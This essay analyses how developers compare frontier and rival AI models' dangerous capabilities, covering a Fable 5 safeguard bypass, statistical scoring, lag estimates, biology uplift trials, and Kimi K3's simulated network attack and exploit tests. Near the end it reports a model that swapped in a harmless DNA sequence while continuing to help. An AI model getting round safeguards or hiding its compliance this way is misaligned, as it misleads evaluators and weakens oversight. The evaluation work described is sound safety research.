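Katie Moussouris, one of the signatories, had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. She argued that every capable model could do this kind of work. She predicted that many foreign and open-weight models would match Fable and Mythos more generally within months.

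Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) also reported that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it named, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration.

That is reasonable evidence for Anthropic's narrow claim that this bypass gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It would be stronger if Anthropic had also reported the prompts, the number of attempts and the false alarms. Some of the flaws were already public, so the models might have seen them in training.

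The evidence doesn't show that Kimi K2.7 was as capable as Mythos 5, and Anthropic didn't claim that it was. In the same announcement, the company described Mythos 5 as more effective at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. Alex Stamos, who led the open letter, told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. Because Fable 5 shares Mythos 5's underlying model, a more general bypass might have unlocked much more capability than the Amazon researchers obtained, though Anthropic reported that nobody had found one.

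The government had given a broader reason for acting. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. Whether those countries already had equivalent models was relevant to that risk. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026) whether the capability was unique to one model, whether unrestricted open-weight models had it, and whether the Commerce Department had tested all models against the same standard.

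Lutnick's public reasons for lifting the controls didn't depend on the answers. Fortune (2026) reported that he approved a limited release of Mythos 5 on 26 June because work with the government to address the risks had produced "significant progress". He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the withdrawal letter, lists three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, work with the government on release standards, and inform it of malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic didn't keep them. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and CAISI had tested it.

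The argument about other models may still have helped in private. In the August *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), senators complained that the two sides had negotiated the resolution outside public view. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee only that the original directive rested on "our evaluation of the risks". The public evidence suggests that Anthropic's commitments and new safeguards ended the suspension, and gives no sign that rival models' abilities did.

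Anthropic has since begun to consider rivals' abilities when deciding what to block. Its draft severity scale for safeguard bypasses measures how much a bypass gives an attacker beyond the tools already available, and a bypass that adds nothing gets the lowest rating. Fable 5's filters are similarly meant to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, while allowing many searches for flaws those models can easily find.

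Anthropic's filters can therefore permit more as rivals improve, much as a competitor clause would allow. If Anthropic tested rivals the way AISLE first did, by handing them the flawed function with hints, it would conclude that many difficult flaws were easy to find. Anthropic's draft scale lowers a bypass's score if the output contains so many false alarms that an attacker needs expertise to sort through them. The rival models used as the baseline should be marked down for false alarms in the same way.

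## How can models be placed on one scale, and how certain is the comparison?

A reproduction compares models on a single task, but a claim that a rival has caught up covers many. Checking that claim requires combining results from different tests, and often the models haven't all been run on the same ones.

Raw percentages are a poor way to place models on one scale because tests differ in difficulty. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 nearly matched DeepSeek V4 Pro on PUMaC, a set of competition mathematics problems, and scored 16 points higher on PortBench. But V4 Pro scored 96% on PUMaC and Opus 4.6 scored 60% on PortBench, so someone who saw only those two scores would wrongly put V4 Pro far ahead.

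A percentage point doesn't represent a fixed amount of ability. A model that improves from 50% to 55% eliminates a tenth of its failures, while one that improves from 94% to 99% eliminates five-sixths. Strong models all do well on easy tests, so a developer could shrink almost any gap in their average scores by adding easy tests.

### Ability and difficulty

CAISI gets around this with item response theory, which psychologists developed, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* explains, to distinguish a person's ability from the difficulty of the test. The AI models take the place of students and the benchmark tasks take the place of exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

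p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time.

CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit its whole set of results. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty. A model that didn't take every test can still get a score, because other models' results show how hard the tests it did take were. For example, V4 Pro attempted only some of the hacking challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond, so CAISI used the fitted values to estimate its score on the full set.

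CAISI reports ability in points, on a scale where a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) Chess ratings use the same scale. Only differences in points matter, since adding 500 points to every model's ability and every task's difficulty would leave the predicted odds unchanged. A score of 800 alone therefore doesn't show whether a model is dangerous.

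In May, V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28, Opus 4.6 scored 999 ± 27 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260 ± 28, where the errors give 95% confidence intervals. Opus 4.6 led V4 Pro by 199 points, so its odds on any task should be 10^(199/400), or about 3.14, times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1, and Opus 4.6's chance is 3.14 / 4.14, or 76%. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, which gives 93%. The same calculation works for easier and harder tasks:

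| V4 Pro's chance on a task | Opus 4.6's chance | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 61% |
| 50% | 76% | 93% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

GPT-5.5's lead in ability is the same in every row, but on the easy tasks in the bottom row it leads by only 9 percentage points. Models tie on saturated tests because easy tasks shrink the gap in scores in this way.

V4 Pro was clearly behind Opus 4.6 on this scale, although the gap between two models is less certain than either model's score. If the errors are independent, they combine as √(28² + 27²) ≈ 39, so Opus 4.6's lead was between about 160 and 238 points. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed between 72% and 80% of the time.

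### Uneven models

The formula assumes that one number captures a model's ability, so a model with a higher score should have a better chance on every task. But suppose a model has an ability of 1,100 in mathematics and 700 in hacking. With equal weight on each subject, its overall score might be about 900. The formula then predicts that it will solve a hacking task of difficulty 900 half the time, but its real chance is 24%. If the two abilities were swapped, the overall score would still be about 900, but the model would solve that task 76% of the time. A developer that looked only at the overall score couldn't tell the two models apart.

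V4 Pro was uneven in this way. The formula implies that, apart from chance, Opus 4.6 should have beaten it on all nine tests, but Opus 4.6 narrowly lost four, all in mathematics and science.

When a model does better in some subjects than others, its overall score depends on how much weight each subject gets. CAISI weighted its five subjects equally, which is one of many defensible choices. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test among the nine tests, so it probably counted for about as much as the three mathematics tests combined.

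The list of tests also changes over time. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 in July, it had dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two percentage points of each other on all seven tests outside hacking. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released four months after GPT-5. GLM-5.2 was better at hacking, which may explain part of the gap, but some of it could come from dropping ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly.

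The ± figures probably don't cover this kind of uncertainty. They describe how precisely the results determine a model's ability, assuming the formula and the choice of tests are right. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, warned in February that common ways of analysing benchmarks can rely on unstated assumptions and misjudge uncertainty. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends stating the statistical model openly, which lets evaluators work out how much of the variation in scores comes from each source.

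An evaluator can reduce the problem by fitting a separate scale for each subject, as CAISI did for hacking in July, but a model's ability can also vary within a subject. Z.ai's own figures, reported by eWeek, show GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at detecting software flaws (84.5% to 83.8%) but far behind at building attacks (54.4% to 78.0%). A narrower scale is also fitted to fewer tasks, so the errors are larger, as they were for Kimi K3's hacking score.

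### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equal

CAISI described GPT-5.4 mini's score of 749 ± 46 as similar to V4 Pro's 800 ± 28. The gap is 51 points, and if the errors are independent, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 105. The interval includes zero, so the difference would not be statistically significant.

But the interval also includes a lead of 100 points, which would mean V4 Pro solves 64% of the tasks that GPT-5.4 mini solves half the time. The data are consistent with the two models being equal and with V4 Pro being noticeably better.

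A standard significance test assumes the models are equal unless there is strong evidence that they differ. A weak evaluation rarely produces such evidence, so the less testing a developer does, the easier it is to report "no significant difference". If the errors on the scores for V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 had been ± 150 instead of about ± 28, even the 199-point gap between them would not have been significant.

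The errors are wider in an example from the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's own combined scale. In data that Epoch AI published in May, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3 that includes GPT-5.5's score of 158.2. A developer could say that K2.6 was statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.5, even though the gap between their scores was equal to most of the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

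Judging the gap between two models from their separate intervals would probably be a misuse of those intervals. For most models in Epoch AI's data, the interval extends much further above the score than below it, which suggests that many of the errors are shared. An error that shifts the whole scale moves both models' scores together and hardly changes the gap between them. Evaluators could publish an interval for the gap itself, so that readers wouldn't have to guess how uncertain it is.

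### Testing for equivalence

To show that two models are equally capable, a developer needs an equivalence test. The developer first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter. The test assumes that the real gap is at least that large, and the data have to rule this out. Drug regulators use this method for generic medicines. They normally require the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's absorption to the original's to lie between 80% and 125%.

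The usual procedure works the same way for AI models. The tester calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap and checks whether the whole interval lies within the margin in both directions. The interval is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.

For V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, the combined 95% error is √(46² + 28²) ≈ 54 points. Multiplying by 1.645/1.96 converts it to a 90% error of about 45, so the interval for the gap runs from about 6 to 96 points. The data establish equivalence with a margin of 100 points but not with a margin of 50, although the real gap could still be smaller than 50.

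The result at 100 is close, and it assumes the errors are independent. If they tended to go in opposite directions, the interval could extend past 100. More importantly, a developer that had already seen the 96 could choose a margin of 100 and pass, so the margin is only a meaningful test if somebody sets it before seeing the results.

Under a competitor clause, the developer only has to show that the rival's model isn't worse than its own by more than the margin. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. If V4 Pro were the developer's model and GPT-5.4 mini the rival's, the figure to compare with the margin would be the upper end of the interval, 96 points.

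The developer shouldn't set the margin alone, because a generous margin would make it easier for the developer to relax its own safeguards. Where the duty is legal, the regulator should set the margin with advice from specialists in the relevant field. Under a voluntary framework, the developer could ask an outside body with no stake in the result to propose a margin, and publish it before testing the rival's model.

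The specialists would have to work out what a gap in points means for harm. Suppose an attack has ten steps that must all succeed, and the developer's model has a 90% chance at each. A rival 100 points behind would have an 83.5% chance at each. If the steps are independent, the developer's model completes the attack 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) and the rival's completes it 16% of the time. With a margin of 100 points, those models would count as equivalent, which looks too wide for long attacks. With a margin of 50, a rival that counts as equivalent could still complete the attack only 25% of the time.

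### From points to months

Policymakers and journalists usually hear about a capability lag in months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) gives a simple formula:

lag = D − T

D is the open-weight model's release date, and T is the earliest date when any closed model had a score at least as high. On Artificial Analysis's index, GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. CAISI also draws a trend line through the models that set a new record for their country, starting with OpenAI's o1.

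Statistical error in the scores has little effect on the estimated lag. V4 Pro scored about the same as GPT-5, and GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than V4 Pro. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about eight and a half months after GPT-5, so the leading models' scores rose by roughly 54 points a month. At that rate, an error of ±28 points in V4 Pro's score would change the lag by about two weeks in either direction. Using a different set of tests could easily change it by more.

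However, the leaders did not improve at a steady rate. Their scores rose by about 200 points in the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, then by 261 in the eleven weeks from Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.5. A rival that stayed eight months behind during such a period would fall further behind in ability. A lag also measures only how long ago the leaders were at the rival's current level, so it can't be used to predict when the rival will reach the level the leaders have now.

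### CAISI's eight months and Epoch AI's four

In May, CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Later that month, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its estimate the previous October had been three months.

These estimates measure different things. CAISI compared one Chinese model with US models, while Epoch AI averaged over several months of the best open-weight releases. They also used different tests.

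The rule for matching models may matter just as much. On Epoch AI's index, K2.6 scores 151.6, between GPT-5 at 150.0 and Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. Under the formula above, GPT-5 doesn't count as a match because its score is slightly lower than K2.6's. Gemini 3 Pro does count, and Google released it five months before K2.6. Matching K2.6 to GPT-5 instead, because its score is closer, would give a lag of more than eight months. CAISI got its eight-month figure by naming a model that performed similarly to V4 Pro.

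Epoch AI's figures contain a similar discrepancy. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points, which it compared with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart, so converting the gap into months this way gives about twice the lag Epoch AI reported, and roughly the lag CAISI reported. The two organisations may therefore disagree less about the models than their headlines suggest.

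Epoch AI's latest estimate, from October, covers only hacking. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 matched the level the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3's score as 160, between GPT-5.4's 157 in March and GPT-5.5's 162 in April. The leading closed models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some of the scores come from only a few tests.

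Epoch AI appears to have counted the six to seven months back from October, when it published the estimate. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, so a lag counted back from then would be about two months shorter. A lag counted back from the current date grows every month until somebody releases a better open-weight model. It is useful to a defender who wants to know what attackers can download today, but it isn't comparable with a lag counted back from the release date.

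### One dangerous ability at a time

Even for a single model, the lag depends on which ability the evaluator measures. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2 in two ways. In the first, the model had five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. In the second, it had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. These are the lags that different evaluators found for GLM-5.2, counted from its release in June:

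| Source | What it measured | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | General ability, on Artificial Analysis's index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

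By CAISI's figures, GLM-5.2 was closer to the leading models in hacking than in general capability. A defender who relied on the general lag would have expected two more months to prepare than the hacking lag allowed. But on AISI's long attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 only until step 11, then stalled. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell below the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the long attack.

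AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. If better scaffolds can help with planning, an attacker might get past the point where AISI's test stopped. AISI did no special elicitation and thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models.

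Lags in other subjects don't show how far models lag in a dangerous capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, which has no obvious bearing on whether a model can help someone make a weapon. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results.

The general lag could be badly wrong for biology, in either direction. On CAISI's two science tests, V4 Pro roughly matched Opus 4.6, which was less than three months old. If written science questions were a good guide to biological danger, the overall lag of eight months would greatly overstate how far behind V4 Pro was. But the ambiguous results of laboratory trials suggest that they may be a poor guide, in which case neither figure is a useful measure of the lag in biology. A developer that wanted to cite a rival's ability in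 biology would need a comparison on biology tasks, with its own margin, and none of these estimates provides one.

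## When does a score show that a dangerous threshold has been crossed?

Even a careful comparison on biology tasks could only show which of two models did better, not whether either had crossed a capability threshold, because developers define most of their thresholds in terms of people and weapons rather than test scores. OpenAI's High threshold in biology, for example, depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

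The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared the biology thresholds of six companies. Most described roughly the same threshold, a model that significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use a biological threat. The companies call the necessary help "significant", "meaningful" or "material", but these words have no agreed definitions. The Forum concluded that a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that it is still unclear which combination of evidence would.

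To get from a score to a threshold, an evaluator may have to establish three things:

- The model can do the relevant tasks in a test.
- It can do them under real conditions, such as in a working laboratory or against a defended network.
- People who use the model can do something dangerous that they couldn't do without it.

A threshold about a model acting alone, such as OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity, depends much more on what the model can do under real conditions. It doesn't require evidence about how much the model helps people.

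### Biology: from written questions to the laboratory

AI models have been beating experts on written biology questions for some time. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives more recent results for 13 open-weight models on 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. All 13 beat the human expert reference score of 31%. If beating experts on such questions were enough to cross a threshold, all 13 would have crossed it.

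The ranking also depends on the kind of task. Beam ranked first on the pathogen questions, with 61%, but eleventh of 13 on each of two tasks that required designing DNA sequences with software tools.

Some of this ability does carry over to people, at least on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 with technical backgrounds who could program, to work on tasks from eight biology benchmarks. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

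In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices also got this much help in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025 (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three.

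The AI group did better on some parts of the work. In that group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. More of them also got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis planned after the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So if 10% of novices would succeed with the internet alone, about 14% would succeed with AI, but anything from 7% to 26% is plausible.

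Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons the models helped less than their test scores implied. The models often produced incorrect DNA sequences, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial doesn't show that the models gave no meaningful help. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, and with so few successes they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models are also well over a year old. A developer couldn't use this result to argue that a rival's current model is below a threshold. But the trial does undermine arguments that infer a crossing from benchmark scores alone, because the participants had access to o3, which had outscored 94% of virology experts.

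### Putting numbers on "material"

A model crosses Amazon's threshold if it can give a non-expert expert-level, interactive instruction that provides "material uplift" and would let them reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) turns that wording into criteria that a study can test.

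The 527 participants wrote plans for fictional attacks, some with an unreleased model and some with only a search engine. One group wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI. Uplift counted as material only if the model improved a grade by at least 10% of the grade's range. The improvement also had to be statistically significant and appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one.

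In all four fields, experts rated more than 10% of the AI-assisted plans as expert-level, which was above the study's cut-off. The share was 69% for chemical weapons and 19% for biological ones. But Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only for radiological weapons, so the model could give expert-level instruction in biology without making novices' plans materially better than those made with a search engine. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the study's thresholds.

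Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experts had to estimate whether they would work. The researchers also chose some of the cut-offs by discussing them with specialists, and other researchers might choose differently. But setting the cut-offs in advance, as is done with the margin in an equivalence test, stops a developer from fitting them to a rival's results.

Reflection AI ran a much smaller trial with a rival's model as the baseline. Ten novices used Beam and ten used Kimi K3 for five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. An expert's scores for the plans averaged 0.4 in the Beam group and 6.6 in the K3 group. But nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, as did eight of the ten K3 users. One K3 user scored 56, and without that score the K3 average would have been about 1.1.

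Reflection AI concluded from the trial that neither model materially helps novices. That is too strong, because the trial had no group without AI, so it couldn't measure how much either model helped. Ten people per group is also far too few to rule out that a model helps one novice in ten. The trial is weak evidence that Beam adds little to the danger from K3, and it can't show whether K3 itself has crossed a threshold.

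### Kimi K3 and the simulated network

Hacking tests can come closer to the real activity because a model can carry out an attack itself. AISI built its 32-step simulated attack, The Last Ones, because ordinary hacking challenges test one skill at a time, while real attacks chain dozens of steps across several machines. GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on AISI's expert-level challenges, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, but it completed The Last Ones in only 2 of 10 attempts.

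In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at the same attack, each with up to 100 million tokens. K3 completed the attack once, while the best closed models had completed it six and seven times out of ten. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

Ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty. This table gives an exact 95% confidence interval for each model's true success rate, assuming its attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. The Mythos Preview result comes from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026).

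| Model | Attacks completed | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.25% to 44.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 2.5% to 55.6% |
| Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 6.7% to 65.2% |
| Leading closed model | 6 of 10 | 26.2% to 87.8% |
| Leading closed model | 7 of 10 | 34.8% to 93.3% |

K3 would have about a 2.5% chance of completing at most one attack in ten attempts if its true success rate were 44.5%, and the same chance of completing at least one if its true rate were 0.25%.

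K3 was probably worse than the best closed models. If it were really as good as the model with seven successes, a gap at least this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. For the model with six successes, the figure is about 6%. The average number of steps also suggests a real gap. But the success counts don't show a clear difference between K3 and GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview, and a developer that wanted to find parity could present that as a tie. The average number of steps suggests that Mythos Preview was better, since it averaged 22 and K3 averaged 17, much closer to Opus 4.6's 16.

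Small improvements at each step could close much of the gap. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model would need about a 93% chance of success at each step to complete the attack 10% of the time, and about a 98.7% chance to complete it 65% of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty, and K3 might have got stuck on a few hard ones. Still, a model that completes an attack once in ten attempts may need only a better scaffold or some further training to succeed far more often.

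### What repeated attempts add

An attacker doesn't have to stop after one failure. If K3's true success rate is 10%, its chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Because the 10% rate is uncertain, so is the chance of success over ten attempts. It would be about 2.5% if the true rate were 0.25%, and over 99% if the true rate were 44.5%. The test therefore shows that K3 can complete the attack, but provides very little information about how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

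Attempts against one company may also not be independent. A failed attack could alert the defenders, or the model could keep making the same mistake. Independence is more plausible if a criminal attacks ten different companies and doesn't care which one he breaks into. If all ten were as weakly defended as the simulation, and the attacker already had a foothold in each, 65% would be a reasonable estimate of the chance of breaking into at least one.

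### What the exploit tests add

UK AISI and CAISI also ran K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model receives a known flaw in Chrome's V8 engine and must build an attack that uses it. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any commands on the target. K3 achieved this on none of the tasks, while the leading US models averaged 20.

K3 completed no attacks, but its overall score was 32% because models get credit for reaching earlier stages of an attack. Someone who saw only the overall score might think that about a third of its attacks had worked. For a threshold that requires finished attacks, the number of completed attacks is more informative.

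K3's failure to achieve code execution on any of the 41 flaws doesn't prove that it can't. The result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 7%, since a model with that rate would have a 5% chance of failing on all 41 (0.93⁴¹ ≈ 0.05). At 7%, an attacker who tried ten more flaws of the same kind would have about a 52% chance of at least one success. To push the upper limit below 1%, the testers would have needed about 300 tasks without a success.

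These calculations account only for chance, not for better elicitation. UK AISI and CAISI called their tests preliminary. They published the first results four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing K3's weights, and they could run only some of their usual tests because of how K3 was hosted. An attacker with the weights could train K3 further, which might raise its true success rate above these limits.

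### Which thresholds could K3 have crossed?

One completed attack is enough to show that K3, once given initial access, can sometimes break into a small, weakly defended network on its own. UK AISI and CAISI drew the same conclusion. K3 would have crossed a developer's threshold set at that level. If the threshold also required K3 to succeed at least half the time, the result would be evidence that K3 had not crossed it, at least with the elicitation the testers used.

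OpenAI sets a higher threshold for its High level in cybersecurity. A model reaches it by removing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. The Last Ones has no active defenders, doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains an attack path that its designers put there. ExploitBench gives the model the flaw, so it doesn't test discovery. K3 might have reached High, but neither test could establish that.

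The evidence counts against the model having reached the Critical threshold, because a model that never achieved code execution with 41 known flaws is unlikely to find and exploit unknown ones in many well-defended systems, or to devise new kinds of attack on them. Success on ExploitBench wouldn't have been enough to show that it had crossed the threshold, since OpenAI ran further tests on Astra after its perfect score there.

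The results don't bear directly on biology thresholds. They also don't show how much K3 would help an inexperienced hacker, because the model worked alone in an environment that experts had set up.

K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks, but that doesn't show that it has crossed a threshold, and the evidence that would show this is missing.

### When a precaution looks like proof

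A developer might point to a rival's own safety label instead of testing the rival's model. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections against misuse and theft that its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes in full. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections and might remove them if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. Its policy required them unless it could show that a model was far enough below the threshold.

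ASL-3 is therefore a level of protection, which Anthropic can apply without having found that a model is dangerous. In a discussion of the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one reader was confused about how a model reaching ASL-3 differed from a model being treated as if it had. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report makes the distinction clearer by describing Opus 4.6 as "subject to" ASL-3 protections.

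Better evidence didn't quickly settle the question. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial could use models including Opus 4, with its safety filters off, but the trial couldn't establish whether AI gave novices meaningful help.

A competitor that treats a precautionary label as proof of a crossing can use it to justify relaxing its own precautions. Suppose developers apply the label, and stronger protections, whenever they see at least a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. If ten models each have exactly a 30% chance, about three will have crossed. Treating all ten labels as proof would therefore produce about seven false positives.

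A labelled model usually comes with strong safeguards, so its label alone wouldn't satisfy a clause like OpenAI's. The danger is greater when someone combines the label with a claim that another model performs equally well, as could happen with ChatGPT agent. A developer could argue that because an open-weight model matches an "ASL-3 model" on biology benchmarks, a dangerous model is available without safeguards, even if nobody had shown that either model crossed the threshold.

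OpenAI's statements about Astra show why exact wording matters. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities, and on 3 September it wrote that Astra "meets our Critical threshold". Only the September statement is a finding that the model had crossed the threshold. A competitor that cited the August statement as proof of a crossing would have turned out to be right, but OpenAI had not yet reached that conclusion.

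A report that a Google model has "reached a threshold" could mean several things, and only some of them would be evidence of a dangerous capability. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels and applies some safeguards before a model reaches them. It also uses lower "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may be getting close. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, Google stated in its documentation for Gemini 3.1 Pro that the model had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the Critical Capability Level. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added another category, Tracked Capability Levels, in some fields.

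Using precautionary labels as proof would also give developers a reason to stop applying them early. A company that expected competitors to respond to a label by weakening their safeguards might wait until it was certain its model had crossed the threshold, leaving the model with weaker protections in the meantime.

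## What can be known about a rival's closed or unreleased model?

What a developer can learn about a rival's closed model depends on how much access the rival allows, and most competitors get no more than the first two levels in this table:

| Access | Who usually has it | What it reveals | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reports | Everyone | The results the developer chose to publish | Omitted or redacted results, and anything after the cut-off date |
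| Public service with filters on | Customers | What users can get, and how often the model refuses | Abilities behind the refusals |
| Version with filters off | Evaluators that the developer agrees to work with | Much of what the model can do without its safeguards | What further training would add |
| Weights | The developer, unless it releases them | What an attacker could achieve by modifying the model | Whatever the tester failed to elicit |

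### Published reports

Developers publish a lot about their own models. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on how the company uses the models internally and on the tests it used to assess Critical capability in biology and cybersecurity. But outsiders see only the evidence the developer selected, which may not be enough to support the conclusion.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, based partly on an internal survey about how people used the models. METR reviewed the report and thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to say much about the risk. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but it would probably have disagreed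 based on the report's evidence alone.

Developers also have good reasons to withhold the details of dangerous results. The prompts and answers that would let a competitor confirm that a model can help make a pathogen would also help someone trying to make one.

### What refusals hide

SecureBio (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, shows how much the result depends on which safeguards are on. The nonprofit tested several versions of OpenAI's model on a hazardous task, getting past the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders:

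| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Full production safeguards (three versions) | 100% |
| Biology filters off, first version | 2.1% |
| Biology filters off, updated version | 100% |
| No biology safeguards of any kind | 0% |

The version without safeguards scored 69.8% on the task. A competitor using the public service would have seen only refusals and couldn't have told whether the model was able to do the task.

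A model with its "filters off" may still be trained to refuse requests. SecureBio told OpenAI that the first version had a low refusal rate, and OpenAI then supplied one that refused every request even without the filters. Evaluators therefore need what SecureBio calls a "railfree" version, which has neither filters nor trained refusals.

Some refusals are hard to spot. The first version sometimes replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. A tester who checked only whether the model handled the original sequence would have recorded a failure, although SecureBio thought the advice could still work for harmful sequences.

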